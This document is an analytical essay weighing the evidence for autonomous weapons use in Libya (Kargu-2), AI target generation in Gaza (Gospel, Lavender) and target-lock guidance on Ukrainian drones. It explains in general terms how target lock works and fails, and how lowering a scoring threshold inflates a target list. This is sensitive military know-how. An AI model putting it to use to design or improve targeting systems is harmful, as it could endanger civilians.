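The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors violations of the arms embargo, described this campaign in a 548-page report. The claim about autonomous weapons takes up two sentences of paragraph 63. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating Haftar forces. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack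 targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Its maker, STM, advertises machine-learning software that works against fixed or moving targets, including vehicles and people.

Because of the word "or", the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft like the TB2 had carried out all the attacks. The term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" is also weak evidence of autonomy, because the panel seems to apply it to loitering munitions in general. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that some people use the two terms interchangeably and that the distinction has long been disputed.

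"Programmed" is the strongest word in the passage, since it suggests that someone had set these weapons up to attack without a link. But a drone with target lock can also finish its attack without a link after a person has chosen the target. "Find" suggests a drone that searches for its own target, but the panel gives no details of such a search and doesn't say whether the link was off during any attack.

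### Deaths, dates and physical evidence

The panel doesn't report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", which in context refers to Pantsir air defense systems, vehicles that fire missiles and guns at aircraft. The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces, but the panel adds that these losses occurred even in "a passive electro-optical role", a term that applies to missile systems rather than soldiers and means that their crews were tracking targets by camera to avoid jamming.

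The panel gives no date for an attack. Some retellings put it in March 2020, probably because the offensive was announced then. The panel held Turkey responsible for transferring the Kargu-2, and its table of embargo violations lists 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the transfer. The drone could have arrived earlier, so the May date neither supports nor rules out an attack in March.

Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, but that it was unclear who had deployed the drones. Wreckage can show that the weapon was there, but Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Establishing which mode was used would require the drone's mission settings, a record of its control link or credible testimony from its crew.

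The same table lists a Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020 among the weapons transferred to the government's side. The panel didn't name a supplier, and the entry doesn't establish that anyone launched the weapon. If someone did, and it worked as designed, its software would have picked the radar to attack, so an autonomous attack in Libya could have happened without the Kargu-2.

The jamming the panel describes in this campaign came from the government's side, which used a Turkish-made system called Koral to neutralize the drones of Haftar's forces. The passage doesn't mention anyone jamming the government's own drones, so there is no evidence that its crews turned to autonomy because they had lost their links.

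### The Turkish denials

STM denied that its drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. EurAsian Times quotes company representative Guleryuz as saying that STM used autonomy only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He added that the technology was "not there yet" and that, ethically, a human should be in the loop.

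His answer implies that the drone already recognizes targets automatically, since its software can tell a human from an animal or a vehicle. The only targeting decision left to the human is which target to choose. STM's promotional videos fit his account, since they show an operator selecting the target and the drone carrying out the dive, but they show only one way of using the drone.

Ismail Demir, then Turkey's defense procurement chief, also rejected the panel's claim. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear mechanism for issuing the final order. That assurance concerns Turkish procedure and would have limited relevance if Libyan crews launched the drones. Both men's statements are evidence against an autonomous attack, but both had an obvious interest in denying the claim, and neither offered a record of what the drones had done.

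### How a possible attack became a "first"

The panel published its report in March 2021, and the two sentences attracted wide attention in late May after Kallenborn wrote about them in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* quotes him as writing that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would likely be the first known case of its kind. He thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find their targets. McDonald was more doubtful. He agreed that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were in use, making it hard to link any casualty to one weapon.

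Other writers dropped some of these qualifications. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cited the panel as saying that government forces had used Kargu-2 drones to strike a retreating column, but omitted the panel's alternative, that piloted aircraft had carried out the strike.

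Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* made the same omission in a direct quotation from the panel. It replaced the mention of unmanned combat aircraft with an ellipsis, which left autonomous weapons as the only attackers. It also said the panel had "revealed" their use.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, presents Libya as one of the first documented cases of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. It attributes this to reports to the UN Security Council but dates the attack to 2021, the year the panel published its findings. The panel's two sentences had not changed since their publication. The Libyan case is therefore not an established precedent, and it does not rule out a claim that the first autonomous killing took place in Ukraine.

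### Judging the weapons on the seven dimensions

The Kargu-2's limited endurance caps the area it can search. At its top speed of 72 km/h, it can fly at most 36 km in its roughly 30 minutes of flight time. If its camera covers a strip 500 m wide, as in the earlier example, it can search no more than 18 square km, and less if it has to fly some distance before it starts searching.

| Dimension | Harop under an operator's control | Harpy as designed | Kargu-2 in Libya |
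|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Wide, with a person watching the camera | Wide, around the place the crew chose | Unknown, but at most about 18 square km |
| Time allowed | About six hours | Up to nine hours | Unknown, but at most about 30 minutes |
| Target class | Anything the operator accepts | Transmitting radars | Unknown; STM advertises vehicles and people |
| Who picks the object and the aim point | The operator picks the object | The software | Disputed |
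| Switching targets | Up to the operator | Possible, since it attacks any radar it finds | Unknown |
| Number of attacks | One | One | One per drone, with the number of drones unknown |
| Recall | Depends on the link | Unknown | Impossible if the link was off |

The available evidence suggests that people chose the Harop's targets in Nagorno-Karabakh. The missions may not have been narrow, because the list of targets grew from air defenses to trucks and troops, and the public record doesn't include the limits that commanders set on each flight. But the machine's role was narrow. Azerbaijani commanders decided on any expansion of the missions, so it doesn't show software gaining more freedom.

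The Harpy is the oldest of these weapons and the clearest example of a machine selecting its own targets. Its main built-in limit is the narrow class of targets it can attack. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross described the autonomous weapons then in use as highly constrained, saying that armies mostly used them against certain military objects, for limited periods, under close supervision and in places without civilians. The Harpy meets the condition about military objects by design, but whether it meets the others depends on the mission, including where the crew sends it.

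If the most alarming reading of the panel's report is correct, the Kargu-2 would reverse this pattern. It would have a much smaller search area and a much shorter flying time than the Harpy, but its software would be choosing among vehicles and people. Kallenborn warned that such software might mistake a child for a soldier. By STM's account, a person chose the target and the drone did something close to target lock. The panel's two sentences fit either version, so Libya is only a possible case of a machine choosing whom to attack.

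## Target selection and drones in Gaza

The best-documented automation in Gaza took place in intelligence offices before any aircraft took off, whereas the dispute about Libya is over what a drone did in the air. Israeli units used software to propose buildings and people to attack, and humans approved and carried out the strikes. The pressure to automate came from the pace of the bombing. Jamming explains little of it, because a computer in an intelligence base has no radio link to a weapon for an enemy to cut.

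### Running out of targets

An air force can bomb only the targets its intelligence staff have found. In two earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and 10 days in 2021, according to intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The Israeli magazine published the investigation in November 2023 with its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call.

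The Israeli military set up a Targets Administrative Division in 2019 to speed up target selection with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division's system produced 100 new targets a day during the 11-day war of May 2021, whereas staff had at times produced 50 in a year. Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, argued for such a system in a 2021 book published under a pen name. He called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

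Israel attacked targets much faster in the next war, which began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. The Israeli military counted 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. The total had passed 22,000 by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

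Software can't account for the whole increase, because Israel already had the software in 2021. Policy changed too. Officers told +972 Magazine that the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, and accepted far more civilian deaths per strike. In earlier wars it had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, a few dozen men whose files analysts could prepare by hand. The new policy made tens of thousands of people eligible as targets, and the army turned to software to find them.

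### How Gospel proposed buildings

The system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes physical objects. Published accounts suggest the following sequence:

1. **Inputs.** The software combines intercepted communications, satellite footage and material from social networks.
2. **Proposal.** It produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other objects that may belong to an armed group, including the homes of suspected members.
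3. **Review.** An analyst checks each proposal. Those that pass go into the target bank, the military's store of approved files, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.
4. **Civilian limit.** Each file on a home states how many civilians an attack would probably kill. An order such as "Collateral Damage 5" opens every file with an estimate of five or fewer.
5. **Strike.** A commander approves the attack and an aircraft carries it out.

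Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of Israel's digital tools. It found less information about Gospel than about Lavender, the system for targeting people, and could not document when or where the army used either. The accounts of Gospel mention no numerical score. The closest thing to a threshold is the civilian limit, which restricts the files the air force may act on but does not affect what the software proposes.

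The officers and the military disagree mainly about the human review of targets. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person checked the targets before each attack but didn't need to spend long on them. Another source, from the targets division, compared the work there to a factory, with staff judged by the number of targets they produced.

The class of targets was also very wide, including family homes and "power targets", the army's term for high-rises and public buildings, as well as weapons stores and tunnels. Sources said the army bombed power targets partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the army's own count, power targets made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. The army had publicly defined the category in 2014, years before it used Gospel in combat, so people had widened the class of targets before the software helped find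 targets within it.

### How Lavender scored people

Lavender became public in April 2024 through +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They are unnamed. The magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian, a British newspaper, as Fortune (2024) reported. The officers described this process:

1. **Training.** Engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which traits they shared. Sariel's book gives examples for a machine of this kind, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
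2. **Scoring.** The software looked for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. **Threshold.** Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.
4. **Human review.** An officer checked the name, in many cases only to confirm that it belonged to a man.
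5. **Location.** Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the person entered his family's home.
6. **Strike.** Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with the current limit and chose a bomb, and the air force attacked the house.

Human Rights Watch independently confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?". It also believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, relies on "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data labels some people as militants and leaves everyone else unlabeled. Without a confirmed group of civilians to learn from, the software can learn what militants have in common more easily than what distinguishes them from their neighbors. A police officer or a militant's cousin may have much the same pattern of calls as a militant.

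The training labels were also imprecise. A source who worked with the data science team said that the people labeled as militants included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers, whom he didn't consider militants. Including them would have raised the scores of other people in civilian jobs.

At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each. At that speed, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours. At an hour per name, it would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day.

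The army allowed this after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. If the 10 percent error rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people on it were marked in error. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US Military Academy, also concludes from the figure that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But the check covered only affiliation, not whether the suspect was carrying the phone the army was tracking. B. said the most common mistake was bombing someone to whom the suspect had given his phone, such as a son or an older brother.

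The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The officers' timelines also conflict. According to the investigation, the army approved adopting Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, while another said the full list went into the tracking programs some weeks later. The practice may therefore have been shorter, or more uneven, than the headline numbers suggest.

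### The military's account

The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects the central claims.

| Point | Officers' account | Military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that scores people as likely militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| People marked | As many as 37,000 | No kill list exists, and an entry alone does not make anyone a target |
| Human review | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | An analyst examines each target independently and an intelligence officer approves it |
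| Errors | About 10 percent, known in advance | No rate given; the tools are said to reduce errors |
| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks | A separate assessment for every strike |

The military gives its fullest denial in IDF (2024), an explanation of both systems that it updated in October 2026. It states that neither tool selects targets autonomously or can be the sole basis for an attack, and that a commander makes the final decision. In November 2023, the military had said that Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", which is hard to reconcile with its later position that the tool only points analysts to material worth examining.

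In a response to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But in February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He explained that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and insisted that people made the final decisions. His lecture is strong evidence that the scoring existed, because he gave it before the war and had no reason to discredit the army. It does not support the claim that review shrank to 20 seconds, which rests on the unnamed officers' accounts.

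Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. The military mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did on shift. An army can require an independent check of every name and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it because their superiors are shouting for more targets. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open and how many targets they rejected would do much to settle the matter.

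No one in this dispute claims that the software launched a weapon. Human Rights Watch concludes that the tools are not autonomous weapons, because a human separately decides on each attack and carries it out. Wood and colleagues likewise treat software that nominates targets as decision support, but they note a common objection that it may worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The 90 percent result gave officers a reason to trust the list, and they could not find the other 10 percent in 20 seconds. B., who was the human in the loop, said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

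B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The military claims more broadly that the tools have reduced harm to civilians. The available death figures give that claim little support, though they can't isolate the effect of the software. In August 2025 journalists reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 militants as killed by that May. By their calculation, at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians, according to the news site Common Dreams. That share depends on how complete the database was, and it covers deaths from every kind of attack. OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), a machine-written summary, reports that in April 2024 UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of Gospel and Lavender and linked it to rising civilian casualties. The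 summary offers no separate evidence about how the tools worked.

### How a lower threshold lengthens the list

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said the number of people marked changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose a district has 10,000 adults, 300 of them militants, and software has scored them all. Of the 100 people who score 90 or more, 90 are militants. Of the 150 who score between 80 and 89, 90 are militants. Of the 400 who score between 70 and 79, 80 are militants. The other 40 militants score below 70.

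| Threshold | People on the list | Militants | Marked in error | Share in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 80 | 250 | 180 | 70 | 28% |
| 70 | 650 | 260 | 390 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list six and a half times as long. It adds 170 militants and 380 non-militants, because most people in the district are civilians and more of them score in the lower range. All three rows use the same software and data.

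An error rate therefore applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. If the army checked its sample at a high threshold and later lowered it, the real share of errors would have risen above 10 percent. B. reported a change in that direction, saying that when the army defined operatives more broadly, the machine began to mark civil defense personnel and police officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and says human involvement arguably matters most in setting it.

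### What was bounded

The clearest limit was geographic. The Gaza Strip is small, and the military's maps divided it into 620 blocks. But more than two million people lived there, so this limit did little to protect them.

The limits on time and number were loose. The officers mention no expiry date for names, and a marked man's name could stay in the tracking program until he went home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the program on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said that if the army called off a strike, staff moved straight on to the next target, and 36,000 more were waiting.

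Lavender was supposed to find only members of two armed groups, but in practice the range of people it flagged depended on the score threshold and the training labels.

The limit on civilian deaths restrained the bombing for a time. B. said that it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because whole families were often at home, and that the army then raised it again. Applying such a limit also requires knowing who is inside a building. The military tracked the evacuation of northern Gaza partly by locating mobile phones from cell towers, so it could mistake an occupied block for an empty one if the residents' phones were dead. Human Rights Watch considers this method too imprecise for the purpose, especially once power cuts had left people unable to charge their phones.

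Sources said the mass bombing of junior suspects' homes later stopped because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon and the United States applied pressure. They also said most of the population had fled the homes that the tracking programs relied on, and none of the reasons they gave was a limit set in advance.

The machine's role was narrow by the test of mission-bounded autonomy, because it scored and proposed targets but could not attack them. The campaign came close to open-ended pursuit because people widened the target class, lowered the threshold and shortened the review, and software made those decisions easy to carry out. This is good evidence that a demand for speed can loosen the limits on targeting, but not that a weapon gained autonomy in flight.

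### The drone swarm of 2021

In July 2021, Fox News relayed a New Scientist report that Israel had used an AI-guided drone swarm to locate and attack Hamas targets during the war that May, possibly the first use of a swarm in combat. The most extreme version of this claim is in OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. According to the entry, the drones identified and attacked targets with no human intervention after launch.

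Accounts closer to the Israeli military describe something more modest. The Times of Israel, as quoted by the American blog Legal Insurrection, reported that small groups of quadcopters flew over southern Gaza, with each drone watching a specific patch of land for rocket or mortar launches. When one detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. According to United with Israel, an advocacy site, the unit's commander told the Israeli site Walla that it had flown more than 30 swarm sorties, which gathered intelligence and "assisted other drones to carry out attacks". The United with Israel article also says the quadcopters need AI to stay coordinated in wind and changing weather.

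On this account, the swarm searched a set of fixed areas for rocket or mortar launches, and the weapons belonged to other units. A launch is easier to distinguish from civilian activity than a suspicious pattern of phone calls is. The accounts don't establish whether a person approved each attack, so they don't fully rule out an automatic chain from detection to strike, but they give no sign of one.

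Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert quoted by the trade site UAS Vision, said it was unclear whether the attacks in Gaza were really the first by a drone swarm. IFLScience wrote at the time that too little was known about the swarm to judge its importance. It also described how Unit 8200 used separate algorithms to locate targets and pass them to commanders, who ordered the strikes. The military called the whole campaign the first "AI war", which makes it easy to confuse the swarm with the targeting algorithms and conclude that the drones both chose targets and attacked them.

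### Drones since 2023

Some of the new equipment that Israel sent to Gaza after October 2023 automates part of an engagement. Daily Alert's *Israel Deploys New Military Artificial Intelligence in Gaza War*, a digest of an AFP news agency report, describes an AI-assisted rifle sight that helps soldiers shoot down drones, and a drone that throws a net around an enemy drone. Both are for use against a narrow class of targets, drones, and a soldier holds the rifle. Arab News has a photograph of a small drone made by XTEND for reconnaissance inside buildings.

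Human Rights Watch found that four of the army's data systems are not autonomous weapons, but that finding does not cover armed quadcopters or loitering munitions, which need separate evidence. A death caused by a quadcopter does not show whether a person or a machine chose the victim, because a soldier watching the video can aim a gun or drop a grenade from one without any target recognition. Showing that a drone selected its own target in flight would require the same kinds of evidence that are missing for the Kargu-2 in Libya. Lavender's scores do not provide that evidence, because a name on an intelligence list does not show how a particular drone found the person.

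## Target lock on Ukrainian attack drones

Target lock is the best-documented software on Ukrainian attack drones. It takes over in the final seconds of a flight, after a pilot has picked a target, whereas the software in Gaza worked on lists of names and buildings long before an aircraft took off. Target lock is a good test of whether battlefield autonomy is mainly a fallback for when a drone loses its link to the pilot, because a fallback should stay narrow even as the technology improves.

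### How the lock works

The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company with the five-step road map to full autonomy, demonstrated its system to CSIS. The pilot flies the drone by video in the ordinary way and looks for a target in an enlarged part of the picture. When a truck appears, the pilot flips a switch, a red square closes around the truck, and the software takes over the flying. In principle, it then repeats a short cycle many times a second:

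1. It searches the newest camera image for the patch that looks most like the marked object, starting near the object's last position.
2. It works out how far the object is from the drone's current line of flight.
3. It turns the drone to close that gap, which also corrects for wind and for the object's own movement.
4. It updates its stored picture of the object, which looks bigger and changes shape as the drone gets closer.

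In The Fourth Law's version, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. All of this runs on board, so it continues if the link is lost.

In its basic form, this software follows a patch of the image without needing to recognize what it shows. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a field test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a target lock module for other manufacturers' drones. The test pilot alone was responsible for telling friend from enemy. When he turned the drone toward the van he was sitting in, the cursor briefly showed the van as a possible target.

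The pilot may still be able to intervene after the lock. In the same test, he twice took back the controls just before the drone would have hit the car it was chasing. Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9, another Ukrainian system, is among the most widely used. It lets the pilot make small corrections after the lock, such as steering toward the thinnest armor on a tank. Pilots can take back control or make corrections only while the link works.

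Euromaidan Press describes a video of the whole sequence in combat, reportedly from a Russian intercept rather than a manufacturer's advertising. The drone loses its control signal several times on the way. A menu then appears for the pilot to confirm a target, and about six seconds later the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". If the signal had failed permanently before that point, the drone would have had nothing to lock on to and the mission would probably have failed.

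### What can break the lock

If the object drives behind a building, the software can no longer find a matching patch. It may be able to use the object's last speed and direction to estimate where the object will reappear, but the estimate gets worse with every second. A pilot who still has video can mark the object again, but without a link the drone will most likely miss.

Changes in a target's appearance cause a slower failure. A truck that turns a corner shows its rear instead of its side, and shade can alter its color. The software updates its stored picture to match, but each update can also include a little of the background, until the drone is following the hedge beside the truck.

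The most dangerous failure for bystanders is the lock shifting to another object. If two similar vehicles pass each other, the tracking square may slide from one to the other. The drone then attacks something nobody chose, and the mistake may not be obvious in the video.

There are no public figures on how often any of this happens in combat, and tests can't show it either. NORDA's drone kept closing in on the car for half an hour, whatever the driver did, but the Times reporter noted that the conditions were easy, with daylight, a single vehicle in clear view, and no branches or power lines in the way. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, reported from a test near Kyiv in which The Fourth Law tried its guidance on an old Lada driving up and down a road, and an employee suggested a dive from just 200 metres. A captain in charge of bringing new technology into Ukraine's Khartia brigade told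 the Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

### How much it improves the odds

CSIS reports much more favorable results. In its interviews, people who use or make the drones estimated that around 10 to 20 percent of attacks succeed without autonomous guidance and around 70 to 80 percent succeed with it. These estimates do not come from a count of flights.

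CSIS also writes that the guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits its own range if the success rate rises from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent, which is 3.5 to 4 times higher, but a rise from 10 percent to the same levels is seven or eight times higher.

The benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Elsewhere in the study, frontline operators say that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of 10 to 15 percent, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. If target lock raised everyone's rate to between 70 and 80 percent, ordinary crews would succeed roughly five to eight times as often, and the best pilots only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often. An army short of experienced pilots therefore has a reason to want target lock even where jamming is light.

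CSIS says crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed is 1 divided by that chance, which is a little over eight at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. The estimates are consistent, but they come from the same set of interviews, so neither is independent evidence for the other. The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which is wrong if a jammer beside the target brings down drone after drone.

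"Success" is also a loose term here, because a drone that hits a tank but misses its weakest point may only disable it. This may be how the captain and CSIS can both be right. A skilled pilot with a clear picture can aim at a weak spot that the software can't pick out, but the software gets more drones to the target.

### Seconds without a pilot

According to CSIS, drones could at first lock on from about 300 metres, and later from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The extra distance helps because a portable jammer protects only the area around it, and a drone that locks on from outside that area can fly through the interference.

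It also lengthens the time the drone may fly on its own. At 100 km/h, a drone covers about 28 metres a second. The table shows how long it flies without control if the link fails at the moment of the lock, and how far a person walking at 5 km/h would get in that time.

| Lock distance | Time to impact | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | 15 m |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 50 m |
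| 2 km | 72 seconds | 100 m |

Hardly anyone could reach the target within 11 seconds unless they were already close to it when the pilot looked, but 72 seconds is long enough for someone to come out of a house at the other end of a field and walk up to it.

The times in the table are for a stationary target. If a truck is driving away at 50 km/h, the drone gains on it at only 50 km/h, so after locking on from 1 km away it takes 72 seconds to reach the truck instead of 36. By then the truck is 1 km farther along the road, so an attack that the pilot started on an empty stretch may end in a village.

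NORDA's module developed in the same way. Early versions could attack from 400 metres and the summer 2025 version from 2,000 metres, which at 100 km/h increases the flight time from 14 seconds to 72. This is a documented increase in the time allowed, one of the seven dimensions. The software has no more objects to choose from, but the pilot's last look at the target is older by the time the drone arrives. The pilot also sees the target less clearly from farther away, since it fills less of the picture.

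### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee is a four-rotor attack drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The New York Times describes a 2025 Bumblebee strike near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses there. Jammers had stopped two earlier attacks by another Ukrainian pilot using ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, used a Bumblebee. They checked the picture against a map, agreed on a building and locked on. The drone lost its link on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It's unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers.

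People chose the building, and the software only flew the drone into it. The greater uncertainty was whether the enemy was inside. The crew was acting on signs that the enemy had moved in, and target lock cannot check who is behind a wall.

According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots told the Times that they had flown thousands more since. These totals don't show how many flights ended in a hit, or how often a drone finished its attack without a link. In the same pamphlet, the manufacturer claims direct hits in more than 70 percent of cases, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site that summarized the Times investigation. This matches CSIS's range, but a sales pamphlet is weak confirmation. Direct hits also don't always stop a vehicle. In April 2025, a Russian armored vehicle kept driving after one Bumblebee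 hit it, until a second one immobilized it.

Russian engineers who examined a downed Bumblebee concluded that it could fly complex routes without navigation systems or even a human pilot. Schmidt's engineers told Ukrainians that a person has to designate the target before an attack. These statements can both be true because the first is about flying and the second is about choosing a target. The full Times article, which a website reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, adds that the Bumblebee had no night camera and that crews saved it for important missions, mainly against artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines.

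### A strike at 20 kilometres

Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a Ukrainian drone pilot, call sign Mex, for the Reuters article *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. He had recently hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away, and said that without the guidance system he "simply could not hit it".

The 20 km strike would take 12 minutes at 100 km/h, but the software didn't necessarily fly the whole distance. Mex describes placing his mark 2 to 3 km from the vehicle during the approach. At the same speed, that last part would take 72 to 108 seconds.

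The pilot says the system was trained to recognize objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that when he marks a car from far away, it adjusts the mark to settle on the car. The system therefore does more than track a patch of the image. If a vehicle is alone on the road, the adjustment corrects imprecise marking. If a truck and a minibus are driving close together, the mark might settle on whichever looks more like the training images. The software would then have selected the vehicle within a stretch of road the pilot chose.

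The US directive would treat those two cases differently, because Mex selected a specific target only in the first. Pavlov and Hunder report that Ukraine's position is that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. A pilot using this system can truthfully say he made the decision, even if what the drone hit would have surprised him.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Security Service struck four Russian air bases with small FPV drones that trucks had carried deep into Russia. It claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compared videos with satellite images, counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Pilots in Ukraine appear to have flown most of the final attacks by remote control over Russia's mobile phone networks.

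The SSU says that some drones lost their signal and "switched to a pre-planned route using AI", and that their warheads went off automatically on contact with a specific target. As the SSU describes it, this fallback is different from target lock, though some people on social media credited the whole attack to artificial intelligence. A locked drone follows an object in its camera image, whereas a drone on a preset route flies to a place that planners entered beforehand and misses if the bomber has moved.

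Winberg takes this view in *We have the technology!*, an article in a Swedish military journal. He suggests that the routes may have ended where intelligence expected a bomber to be parked, and says that following a set path "is not the same as having AI". He also points out that the released videos show pilots steering the drones. The videos are good evidence about those flights, but the drones in them had a working link, so they can't show what the other drones did.

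CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* gives AI a larger role. CSIS thinks it likely that planners trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum, and that the software then helped the pilots find weak points such as fuel tanks. Winberg traces the museum story to a social media account that named no source. But CSIS says there is no public confirmation that any drone autonomously carried out an AI-assisted strike, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, found no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final approach.

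Spiderweb is therefore poor evidence for target lock, though people often cite it as a landmark for AI. It's better evidence that the planners expected to lose links to the drones and prepared for it. The mission was narrow on any of these accounts, because the SSU had spent 18 months preparing to attack particular kinds of aircraft on particular military airfields.

### Interceptors, where speed matters as well

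Ukraine also puts target lock on interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. An article on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, describes the LITAVR, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company F-Drones that the military uses against Shahed-type drones. The system highlights a target at up to 2 km, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone then flies at it by itself. The operator can still adjust the thrust and set off the warhead.

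At its top speed of 300 km/h, the LITAVR interceptor covers about 83 metres a second. If the video reaches the operator half a second late, the interceptor is about 42 metres ahead of where it appears to be, which is easily enough to make it miss at the end of a chase. Target lock would therefore help even without jamming. FPV operators, who have a milder version of the same problem, told CSIS about signal delays of two to three seconds. CSIS concludes that against a fast vehicle, the delay alone may make automatic guidance necessary.

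The time without control depends on the direction of approach. If the target flies at 180 km/h, the two drones close a 2 km gap in 15 seconds when they meet head-on, but the interceptor needs a minute to catch up from behind.

Target lock seems to be more than a fallback for a lost link, because it also helps interceptors hit fast targets, even without jamming. Interception is also among the least worrying uses of target lock, because a Shahed in flight has nobody on board and is hard to confuse with a civilian object, although its falling wreckage can still cause harm on the ground.

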